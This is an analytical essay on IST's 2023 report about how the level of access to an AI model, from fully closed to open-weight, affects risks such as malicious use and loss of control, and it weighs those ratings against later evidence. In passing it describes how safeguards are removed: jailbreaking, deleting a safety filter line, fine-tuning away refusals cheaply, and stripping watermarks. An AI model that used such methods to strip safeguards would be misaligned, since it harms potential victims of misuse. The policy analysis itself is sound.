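# The IST report "How Does Access Impact Risk?" on AI model openness and risk

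## Where the report came from and its seven levels of access

*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, by Zoë Brammer, examines how the risks that an AI model poses to individuals, groups and society change as its developer gives outsiders more access to it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published the report on 13 December 2023. Brammer divides access into seven levels, which she calls the gradient of access, whereas much of the public argument at the time treated the matter as a choice between "open" and "closed". She rates six kinds of risk at each level in a table called the risk matrix. She summarizes the benefits of openness briefly but leaves them out of the matrix because the project aimed to reduce harm.

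The report covers foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a prominent example in 2023. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. The weights hold most of what the developer has paid for. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10 million to $100 million, while the finished weights usually fit into less than 256 gigabytes. Anyone who has the weights, suitable hardware and the code that specifies the model's structure (its architecture) can run the model.

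A developer can also let people use a model without giving them the file. With API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet and receive only its output. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, whether or not its training data and code are also public. The difference matters a great deal for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to change how it behaves. Developers fine-tune their models to refuse dangerous requests, among other things. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, and Seger and colleagues think a graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to do this, though experience helps.

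Events in 2023 had brought these distinctions into politics. In February Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered its language model LLaMA to researchers, approving applications case by case. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the complete model on the message board 4chan, as The Verge reported in *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Meta said that it would not give up its open research practices, according to Fortune (2023). In June two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. In the letter, which the Office of Senator Josh Hawley published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API instead. Their question anticipates Brammer's approach.

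Meta, by contrast, released Llama 2 in July with the weights included, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) cited more than 100,000 requests for the first model as a sign of demand. The company called Llama 2 open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate because the licence excludes commercial users with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids anyone to train other language models on the output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, objected to the "open source" label as misleading.

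On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which includes a section on powerful models with "widely available" weights. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the risks, the benefits and the options for regulation. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on the task and eventually found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Brammer's report came out six weeks after the order, before the NTIA's study.

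### How IST produced the report

The work took six months. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) held closed-door meetings with AI developers, researchers and practitioners, interviewed experts, sent a survey to leading AI labs, think tanks and academic institutions, and had its staff research the literature, according to its *IST, industry and civil society contributors release report assessing risks* (2023). The working group then revised the matrix over many rounds of debate. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy concerned with AI and data science, funded the project. IST still described the group's conclusions as preliminary in February 2024, in *Announcing New Philanthropic Support for IST’s AI Foundation Model Access Initiative* (2024).

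Where the group found no research to draw on, it based the ratings on its members' collective judgment, and Brammer marks the places where this happened. But readers have little way to examine that judgment, because the report does not give the survey questions, the number of respondents, or how far the members disagreed about any single rating. The matrix is best read as structured expert opinion rather than measurement, though such opinion is respectable in a new field.

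IST lists fifteen contributors by name and thanks others who could not be named publicly. The contributors held different views on openness. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, had responded to the LLaMA leak by writing that "Open sourcing these models was a terrible idea", as The Verge reported. Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher who works on openly released models. Elizabeth Seger, Markus Anderljung and Aviv Ovadya co-wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which recommends that developers hold back the weights of some future models, at least initially. Brammer draws heavily on that paper, so some of the report's reviewers were reviewing the use of their own work. IST notes that the contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

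### The seven levels

The gradient adapts one from Solaiman (2023), *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which looked at five years of releases and arranged them in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access (use through a website or chat window), API access, downloadable access and fully open. Brammer drops staged release and hosted access, makes publishing a technical paper its own level, and splits both API access and downloadable access in two.

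The report's account of what a developer can control comes largely from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane proposes that developers treat a model as a tool to which they give limited access, rather than as information they either share or keep secret. To do so, they need controls on use (who may use the model, and for what) and on modification, because a user who can alter or rebuild the model can remove the controls on use. Brammer's list of the parts a developer can release separately, such as architecture, weights and code, comes from Seger and colleagues.

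| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer still controls | Brammer's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Fully closed | Nothing | Everything | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
| 1. Paper publication | A technical paper, sometimes with details of training | The model, but not what readers do with the knowledge | None |
| 2. Query API access | The model's output in reply to their requests | Filters, monitoring, rate limits, revocation of access | "ChatGPT-2" |
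| 3. Modular API access | Output, plus information about training or access to some components | Logging, revocation, a bar on fine-tuning | GPT-2 |
| 4. Gated downloadable access | Files to run on their own machines, after they register, apply or accept terms | Some knowledge of who has the files; terms of use | Meta's OPT-175B |
| 5. Non-gated downloadable access | The same kind of files, with no registration, payment or terms | The choice of which components to withhold | None |
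| 6. Fully open access | Every component | Nothing | BigScience's BLOOM, Mistral 7B |

At Level 0, the public may not even know the model exists, although Solaiman points out that a developer can build a closed model into a product. At Level 1, outsiders get knowledge but not the model itself. A detailed paper can save work for anyone who wants to build something similar, though Brammer adds that it helps only readers who can apply the knowledge and could not have found it themselves.

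Developers have the most means of control at Levels 2 and 3, where every request goes to the developer's server. The developer can check which account sent the request, screen it for harmful content, run the model, screen the answer and keep a record of the exchange. A rate limit, which caps the number of requests a user can make in a given period, hinders automated scraping and attacks that flood the server. Shevlane reports that when OpenAI offered its GPT-3 models this way, it distinguished between uses it considered generally safe, those it prohibited and those it would judge case by case. OpenAI could watch for violations and block the users responsible, and it could change the rules later because the model had never left its servers.

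None of this is fully secure. Users can word requests to get past the safeguards, which is called jailbreaking, or use a model's answers to train an imitation. They can also uncover details the developer hasn't published. According to Solaiman, outsiders used a testing tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API. In each of these cases, though, the developer can check its logs and shut off access.

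The developer loses both when a user downloads the model. The model runs on the user's hardware with the user's version of the code, and no request passes through the developer's server. The user can leave out any filter that sits in the surrounding software. Seger and colleagues note that removing the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, only required deleting a single line of code. Safeguards trained into the weights take more effort to remove, because the user needs suitable data and computing power for fine-tuning, but nobody is monitoring the attempt. Hardware remains an obstacle. In 2023 consumer machines could not run the largest models, though Brammer observes that developers were already transferring the abilities of large models into smaller ones, which lowers that barrier.

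Gating, the difference between Levels 4 and 5, gives the developer only limited control. The developer learns who has asked for the files and can make applicants accept conditions, but cannot see what they do afterwards. Solaiman considers gating a useful barrier but an unreliable technical mechanism, because researchers share files and passwords with one another. Meta vetted applicants for LLaMA, for example, but the model's files leaked after a week.

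Brammer states under Level 6 that a developer cannot reverse a full release, but the same is true from Level 4 onwards. A developer can close a download page or cancel somebody's licence, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. Seger and colleagues write that there is "no 'undo' function". They add that a developer who discovers a flaw and publishes a corrected version cannot make people install it, and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has a reason not to. The important line on the gradient is therefore between Levels 3 and 4. The remaining steps, from gated to ungated and from ungated to fully open, change how many people have the model and how easily they can rebuild or adapt it.

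### Weak points in the definitions

Brammer calls the gradient "necessarily reductive" and says it leaves out the timing of a release and any limits on distribution other than gating. Leaving out timing makes the examples confusing, because GPT-2 seems to appear at two levels. The Level 2 example is "ChatGPT-2", which is not an OpenAI product, but the footnote cites a paper about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 appears again under Level 3 as a model whose developer widened access in stages.

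OpenAI widened access to GPT-2 in stages by publishing the model itself, a plan that Irene Solaiman and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). There were four versions, though Brammer counts five. OpenAI released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019 and one with 355 million in May. The intervals gave researchers time to study the risks of each model before a more capable one came out. In November OpenAI released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, "along with code and model weights". By Brammer's definitions, this is downloadable access, and it had reached at least Level 5 by the end.

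The mix-up probably comes from adapting Solaiman's gradient, in which staged release is a separate level and GPT-2 is its example, with a remark that the model might count as downloadable today. Brammer removed the level but kept the example, then used Shevlane's term "structured access" for the gradual opening of a model. Shevlane uses the term for controlled interaction, regardless of the speed of release. He explicitly excludes GPT-2 because users could modify the copies they had, and temporarily withholding the larger versions was only "selective disclosure". GPT-3 would have been a better example for Level 2 because its original API only allowed users to send queries.

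Level 6 also has a doubtful example. Solaiman distinguishes a downloadable model from a fully open one mainly by whether the developer withholds some component, such as the training data. BLOOM, which more than a thousand researchers built in public, fits the fully open category. Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral AI, fits only if the company released the training data with the weights. Brammer does not address this and cites only the company's launch announcement. If Mistral withheld the data, the model belongs at Level 5, which otherwise has no example.

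Brammer never settles which components define which level. The list of commonly released components leaves out training data, but the description of downloadable access names both training data and weights among the things a developer might withhold. Users without the training data can still run and fine-tune the model, whereas users without the weights have to train it themselves, which in 2023 only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could afford for a frontier model. Seger and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a model as open only if at least its architecture and weights are public. The same condition at Levels 4 and 5 would define Brammer's gradient more clearly.

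A one-word error has a similar effect at Level 1. Brammer, citing Seger and colleagues, warns that a paper might make a model more capable by publishing its "optimal parameters". Seger and colleagues wrote about hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses for the training run. Parameters, as Brammer's own footnote explains, are the adjustable values inside the network, or weights, and a developer who published those would be giving far more access than Level 1 describes.

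The report also leaves unclear which models the gradient covers. In the first footnote, Brammer defines foundation models as systems that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. Seger and colleagues reserve that description for a narrower class, *highly capable* foundation models, and define foundation models in general by their adaptability. GPT-2 falls well short of Brammer's definition. The wording lets readers apply the matrix to only the most powerful models or to everything on a download site, and they would interpret it quite differently in each case.

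The most important fault concerns Level 3, modular API access. Brammer describes it as allowing research while the developer prevents users from modifying or fine-tuning the model. But the literature behind the gradient already covered fine-tuning through an API. Shevlane mentioned in 2022 that OpenAI planned to offer it for GPT-3, Solaiman lists it as a possible API function, and Seger and colleagues discuss how the API's owner can supervise it by inspecting the data that a customer submits for training. The customer can change the model's behaviour without holding the weights, and the developer can still see the attempt and refuse it. API fine-tuning leaves more room for misuse than Level 3 as Brammer defines it and much less than Level 4, but the gradient has no level for it. Level 3's low ratings for several risks depend partly on this omission.

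## How the report rates six risks at each level

Brammer rates six risks at each of the seven levels, on a five-step scale from relatively low to relatively high. Malicious use is using a model to harm others, for instance through fraud, disinformation or attacks on infrastructure. Compliance failure means that nobody can enforce a model's safeguards, its terms of use or the law on its users. "Taking the human out of the loop" is her name for loss of control, in which a model acts, improves itself or copies itself without human oversight. A capability overhang is an ability that the developer did not foresee. In a race to the bottom, developers skimp on safety to release before their competitors. A model reinforces bias when it entrenches existing prejudice or economic inequality.

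| Risk | 0 Closed | 1 Paper | 2 Query API | 3 Modular API | 4 Gated download | 5 Ungated download | 6 Fully open | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | L | L | LM | M | MH | MH | H | Downstream |
| Compliance failure | L | L | L | L | M | MH | H | Both |
| Human out of the loop | L | L | L | L | M | MH | H | Both |
| Capability overhang | L | LM | L | L | MH | MH | H | Upstream |
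| Race to the bottom | L | M | L | M | MH | H | H | Upstream |
| Reinforcing bias | MH | L | H | MH | M | M | M | Upstream |

L = low, LM = low-medium, M = medium, MH = medium-high, H = high.

Brammer's scale ranks the ratings but attaches no probabilities or amounts of harm to them, so a high rating for bias may not be as serious as a high rating for malicious use. It is therefore safer to compare ratings within a row than between rows. Between Levels 3 and 4, where users first get the files, the rating for overhang rises by three steps, and the ratings for compliance failure and loss of control each rise by two. The rating for malicious use rises by only one step because it has been climbing since Level 2.

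### Upstream and downstream risk

The last column shows where each risk comes from. Upstream risks come from how the developer designed, trained or tuned the model, while downstream risks come from what users do with it. Malicious use is the only one of the six that Brammer considers purely downstream.

The report rates upstream risk higher when a model's weights are published, even though publishing them does not worsen a hidden flaw that was there when training ended. Brammer argues, across several categories, that access determines who can still do something about the flaw. Leading labs generally have more money, computing power and expertise than users do, so upstream risk builds up mainly when a developer fails to act, and downstream risk when users do act. A developer that hosts the model can notice the flaw, correct it for everyone or cut off access. Once users have their own copies,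 it can't, and the same flaw is more likely to end in harm. She adds that unknowns amplify risk, which matters most for abilities nobody has discovered yet.

This answer is sound but incomplete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, draws the same contrast between hosted and open-weight models. Seger and colleagues explain that even harmless users may not install a corrected version, because a safety update to a model often removes an ability, whereas an ordinary software update usually improves the program for its user. For example, someone who makes nude art with an image generator will not want a version that refuses to produce it.

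Users can also introduce flaws. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning on innocent, commonly used data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. This blurs Brammer's distinction between upstream and downstream risks. She calls capability overhang upstream, yet she raises its rating at Level 4 partly because users will fine-tune the model and bring out new abilities. By her own definitions, overhang should count as both.

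### Malicious use

Brammer rates malicious use low at Levels 0 and 1 because anyone wanting to misuse the model would first have to build or reconstruct it, which takes a lot of money and expertise. The rating rises to low-medium with a query API because users can try to jailbreak the model into producing harmful content, such as bomb instructions or a fraudulent message. It rises to medium with modular access because what users learn about the model's components could help them reverse-engineer it or build a harmful one.

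Download is the turning point because users can then alter the model itself and no longer have to trick or imitate it. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, whereas running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Brammer rates both Levels 4 and 5 medium-high. Gating may help a developer trace who took the files, but she does not think it prevents enough misuse to justify a lower rating.

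The report rates Level 6 high because malicious users can modify the model as far as their resources allow. The only experiment Brammer cites for this row is from 2023, when researchers removed the safety training from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. But Llama 2 came with terms of use, so by her definitions it belongs at Level 4, and people who download weights at Level 4 or 5 can modify them just as freely. Rating Level 6 higher makes sense only if the developer withheld the weights at the lower levels, which her definitions allow.

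Researchers disagree about how much protection attackers' lack of resources provides. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models of 2026 takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Seger and colleagues argue that some kinds of misuse need only a few good answers from a model, because a single critical vulnerability may be enough to disrupt infrastructure. A fraud operation that must produce millions of messages has much higher running costs.

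The row covers only what attackers gain. Brammer notes that defenders can also use AI to find and repair vulnerabilities, but she leaves to a separate IST project the balance between cyber attack and defence and how openness affects it. This is a large omission. Openness has usually favoured the defenders of ordinary software, because patches are fairly easy to write and automatic updates distribute them. Seger and colleagues tentatively expect open AI models to favour attackers more than open software does, because developers often can't locate the source of a model's flaw or repair it completely. Tse and colleagues count defence among the benefits of open weights, because security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own machines without depending on a few closed providers.

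### Compliance failure

The risk of compliance failure stays low from Level 0 to Level 3, because the developer runs the model and enforces the rules. At Level 4 the rating rises to medium, because the developer can no longer see whether users keep to the terms, though a developer that vets applicants still knows whom it dealt with. It loses that knowledge at Level 5, which Brammer rates medium-high. Level 6 is rated high, because users can change every component and pass the model on freely.

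*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of how little a licence can do to restrict use. Meta's licence prohibits military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Rules on labelling AI-generated content are also hard to enforce. A company that hosts a model can put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into everything the model produces, but Tse and colleagues say that people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave the watermark out or remove it by fine-tuning.

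Brammer goes too far when she writes that fully open models can spread beyond the jurisdiction of any authority. Someone who commits fraud with a downloaded model is still breaking the law where they live. But regulators no longer have a single company that they could order to stop it.

The low ratings for compliance failure at the closed end depend on the developer behaving well. Brammer defines that risk to include developers that ignore the rules, and outsiders can hardly check what a company does with a model they have never seen. She rates Level 0 medium-high for bias because of this same secrecy, which should also have raised its rating for compliance failure.

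### Loss of human control

Loss of control has the same ratings as compliance failure at every level. Brammer thinks this risk depends mainly on what the developer intended the model to do and how they designed it. Access matters because someone who downloads the model can maliciously or carelessly fine-tune it to act without approval. A responsible developer builds in safeguards against this, but they work only while the developer controls the model. Brammer acknowledges that no known study had found a loss-of-control outcome, so these ratings are the working group's best estimate.

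The estimate looks weakest at Level 2. Brammer's definition includes models that act on their own decisions without human verification, and people were already building such systems in 2023 on models they could not download. Seger and colleagues describe AutoGPT, an open-source program that gives GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 one prompt after another, so the user only has to set the overall goal. OpenAI could cut it off, which is a good reason to rate hosted models lower than downloadable ones, but not to give them the same rating as a model that nobody outside the company can use.

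Research has not yet filled the gap at the open end either. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open weights increase because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

### Overhang, the race to the bottom and bias

For capability overhang, Brammer considers how likely an unforeseen ability is to appear, how much harm it could lead to, and whether the developer will deal with it in time. A published paper gets a low-medium rating because the developer can't control what readers do with it. At Levels 2 and 3 the rating drops back to low, provided the developer monitors use and maintains its safeguards. The working group concluded that outsiders make most of these discoveries, and an API gives many outsiders access. One of Brammer's examples is a user who got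 ChatGPT to simulate a computer. The lower rating still makes sense if it is about harm rather than discovery, because the developer can see what the user has found and restrict it.

The ratings for a race to the bottom assume a "winner takes all" market, in which the most widely adopted model profits at its competitors' expense. Papers and modular APIs can reveal enough technical detail to help competitors catch up and show them where to cut corners. Plain queries reveal little, so the rating at Level 2 is low. A downloadable model lets everyone start from the best model available, although gating may keep it from some rivals. But Brammer also lists protection against monopoly as a benefit of openness. If open models do protect against monopoly, the winner has less to gain, and the assumption is weakest at Levels 5 and 6, where she rates this risk highest.

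Openness can reduce bias because outsiders who examine a model may discover its prejudices. A closed model is rated medium-high because outsiders can't examine it, and a paper explaining the model reduces the rating to low. Brammer gives her highest rating to query API access, where a popular chatbot may give biased answers to millions of people who can't see how it produced them. She assumes that modular access has fewer and more expert users, and that downloadable models have fewer still, with a better view of the components. But the rating stays at medium up to Level 6 because people may keep using a biased copy after the developer has corrected the original. Her assumption about the number of users is questionable, since a company can host someone else's open-weight model and sell access to it.

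### One model at three levels

Suppose a company offers a chat model through a query API, and a fraudster wants it to write emails that impersonate banks. Brammer rates this level of access low-medium for malicious use and low for compliance failure and loss of control. The fraudster can try to word requests so that the filters miss them, but every request passes through the company's servers, and the company can close the account. Closing it would also stop the fraudster from using the model in a program that sends the emails without anyone checking them.

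The company then lets registered users download the weights. Malicious use is now rated medium-high and the other two risks medium, each two steps higher than before. The fraudster registers under a false name, downloads a copy and trains away the refusals. This breaches the company's licence, but the company will probably never find out, and it has only the false name on file.

A year later the company releases everything, including the training data, without conditions. All three ratings are now high. The fraudster, who has had a copy for a year, gains very little. The release mainly helps people who never registered, people the company turned away, and people who can use the training data to rebuild the model. In the matrix, this second move raises the ratings for compliance failure and loss of control by two steps, as the first move did, although the company had already lost most of its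 control after the first.

None of these ratings measures the model's abilities, so a model whose emails fooled nobody would get the same ratings. They also don't measure marginal risk, which depends on what the fraudster could have done without the model.

### Benefits and alternatives to openness

The matrix leaves out benefits, and Brammer weighs them only in her conclusion. The opportunities she lists earlier, such as better cyber defence, faster science and personalized medicine, are mostly benefits of AI in general, and a model behind an API could provide many of them. In the conclusion, she turns to what supporters hope openness in particular will do, which is let researchers check and reproduce each other's work and let smaller companies compete in a market that a few would otherwise dominate.

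She then argues for restraint. Most of the benefits are downstream, so users, labs and regulators have to invest time and resources before anyone enjoys them. Most of the risks, however, are at least partly upstream, and when they depend on misuse, one person or a small group can sometimes cause the harm without significant new resources. Developers and governments could also secure many of the same benefits through structured access and regulation.

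There is good evidence that users have to work to get the benefits of open models. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of the economics of finding software flaws with AI, notes that users of open weights save on API fees but pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and validation. Many users were slow to switch even where it was easy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the text there at an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments), while open models that performed about 90% as well averaged $0.23. Moving more work to open models would have been worth an estimated $25 billion a year worldwide. The delay was short, though. By July 2026, closed models from the four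 leading US laboratories had 23% of OpenRouter's traffic.

However, being downstream doesn't make a benefit smaller, and malicious use is downstream too. Brammer's stronger point is that thousands of people have to do useful things with a model before the benefits add up, while a single attack could do great damage. Whether that damage would outweigh the benefits depends on the size of each, and she estimates neither. She would have had little data to work from. As late as 2025, Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic impact of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

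Her claim about alternatives is strongest for safety testing. Seger and colleagues propose that developers give vetted auditors and researchers deeper access through special APIs, and reward members of the public who report dangerous behaviour. OpenAI tried such rewards with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, though they seemed to contain few problems its own testers had missed. Seger and colleagues admit that a developer who picks its own auditors can pick lenient ones, and can steer supposedly independent research by deciding what people may look at. They suggest an outside body could allocate access instead.

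For scientific work, ordinary hosted access is a poor substitute for the weights. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that some behaviour is possible. Evaluating or comparing closed models works only in principle, because companies alter and retire them. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% in the three months from March 2023, and neither GPT-3.5 version tested is still available. Closed models don't suffice at all for research into a model's internal mechanisms.

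Michaelov and colleagues have in mind closed models that return only text, but structured access can allow much more. Shevlane suggested in 2022 that developers could let academics test a model's internal workings remotely. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this kind of access, including fine-tuning, through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Such access carries some risk that evaluators could reconstruct parts of the model, and companies have to be willing to offer it. Other benefits require the weights themselves. For example, a hospital that has to keep patient records on its own premises can't send them to a developer's API.

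Brammer is least convincing on monopoly. She writes that structured access, rate limits and gating could also prevent one, but all of these let the developer decide who uses the model, and a rate limit doesn't help a competitor. Shevlane recognises the problem and suggests that governments could regulate decisions about access or developers could hand them to other bodies. Seger and colleagues argue that openness spreads less power than its supporters hope, because few organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, and a company that publishes one can build outsiders' improvements into its own products. They would rather spread control through regulation, citizens' assemblies and elected oversight boards. But governments or the companies would have to agree to these measures, whereas a single developer can publish its weights without anyone else's approval.

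## Do the ratings hold up against later evidence?

The most serious objection to ratings like Brammer's appeared eleven weeks after her report. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers who warn about open-weight models need to establish the marginal risk, which is the danger open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already pose. For example, a model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

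The paper criticises a way of reasoning that was common in misuse research. It isn't a reply to IST, but it affects Brammer's report because one of the studies it faults is *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, her main source on the dangers of release. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

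### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysing any kind of misuse. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then works out how much of this harm already happens without open models and how well existing defences contain it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the harm, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

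Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to one study in each of seven areas: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, and child sexual abuse material. Six of the seven studies were incomplete. The one on cyberattacks, by Seger and colleagues, neither described the existing risk nor gave evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open release increases the danger.

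In the first of their own two examples, automated searches for software vulnerabilities, they considered the marginal risk low because attackers already had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of an attacker succeeding with an open one. In the second, fake sexual images of real people, they found the marginal risk considerable because open image generators had already caused documented harm and could run on ordinary phones and laptops. Brammer's matrix puts both kinds of misuse in the same row and gives them the same rating.

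Two models can get the same rating even if making them fully open would add far more harm in one case than the other. Suppose criminals in a city commit 1,000 successful frauds a year without AI. A weak model would raise the number to 1,005 if offered through an API and 1,010 if fully open. A much stronger model would raise it to 1,050 through an API and 1,500 if fully open. Brammer rates malicious use high for both models at Level 6, yet choosing full openness over an API adds 5 frauds a year for the weak model and 450 for the stronger one. The increase also depends on what other developers have released. If a rival had made an equally strong model fully open a month earlier, criminals would already be committing frauds at a rate of about 1,500 a year, and the new release might add almost none.

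Brammer uses this kind of reasoning at Level 1, where she writes that the risk of publishing a paper depends partly on whether others could have obtained the knowledge by other legitimate means, which she calls "counterfactual possession". The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the paper but not to have made the discovery themselves. The same is true of model weights, since a state with its own AI laboratories may not need them and an amateur may not have the hardware to run them.

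But Brammer doesn't apply the idea systematically at Levels 4 to 6. She comes closest in her discussion of the race to the bottom, where she says the most powerful downloadable model of the day sets the baseline for every developer. If she had applied that baseline to malicious use too, the tenth-best open model would have a much lower rating than the best.

### Why a small added risk can still matter

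An estimate of marginal risk describes the situation at one time, but a developer can't take back a release, as Kapoor and colleagues accept. This matters less when defenders can catch up. An old model that can find a software vulnerability is of little use to an attacker once the software company has fixed the vulnerability and its customers have installed the update. People whose faces appear in fake sexual images have no such remedy. Kapoor and colleagues concede that people will continue to misuse the image generators that are already public, even if future ones have robust safeguards.

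The loss of monitoring also makes marginal risk harder to measure, because nobody can count the misuse of private copies. A lack of reported misuse is therefore less reassuring for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. The difference is limited, though, because security teams legitimately search for vulnerabilities, and a company hosting a model can't easily tell whether a customer doing so is an attacker.

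Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers release models in turn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten companies each publish a model that adds 40 frauds a year. Each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but together they have added 400 frauds a year.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out AI takeover scenarios. Their objection is therefore strong against Brammer's ratings for malicious use, but it has little bearing on those for capability overhang or loss of control.

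### Ability, users and usability

Several of Brammer's ratings jump at the point where a model can be downloaded, although the gradient's seven evenly spaced levels suggest that risk rises in similar steps. The matrix also doesn't account for how capable a model is, and the range of abilities has become much wider since GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs. Some models of 2026 can carry out much of a simulated attack on a corporate network.

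Who gets access also matters. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it offered the model for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes Mythos as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) from start to finish on its own. Defenders in the programme used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

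Mythos was at Level 0 for the general public and closer to Level 2 for the defenders Anthropic chose. Its main safeguard was that Anthropic chose who could use it. Brammer's gradient can't represent this because the gradient applies gating only to downloads.

The Chinese developer Z.ai briefly tried the same approach in August. It considered its new model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, it tested and strengthened its controls and gave selected security partners access. The partners with access to Mythos had a longer head start, of more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights became public.

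Making a model available also doesn't mean that people can use it. *Beyond Release* (2025), which Solaiman co-wrote, points out that release methods usually concern what a developer makes available, and examines what people need in practice, such as computing power and technical skill. The computing power needed for a given level of performance falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research institute's findings, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

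### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open release adds less to what attackers can do if closed models are much more capable than open ones, at least when attackers can get past the closed models' safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this gap in mid-2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, ranging from problems for people with little security knowledge to work that usually takes a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, was five months behind.

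AISI also tested whether models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. Overall, AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

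The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts may prefer a cheaper model that fails more often.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with closed models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and Mythos from April (165). The best closed models had reached 171 by then, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, though they warn that some scores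 come from only a few tests.

Open models are closer to the frontier in general ability. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

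A half-year gap gives defenders time to use the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers can download similar models. It also means withholding a dangerous model only postpones the problem unless other developers withhold similar models too.

### Testing and strengthening models before release

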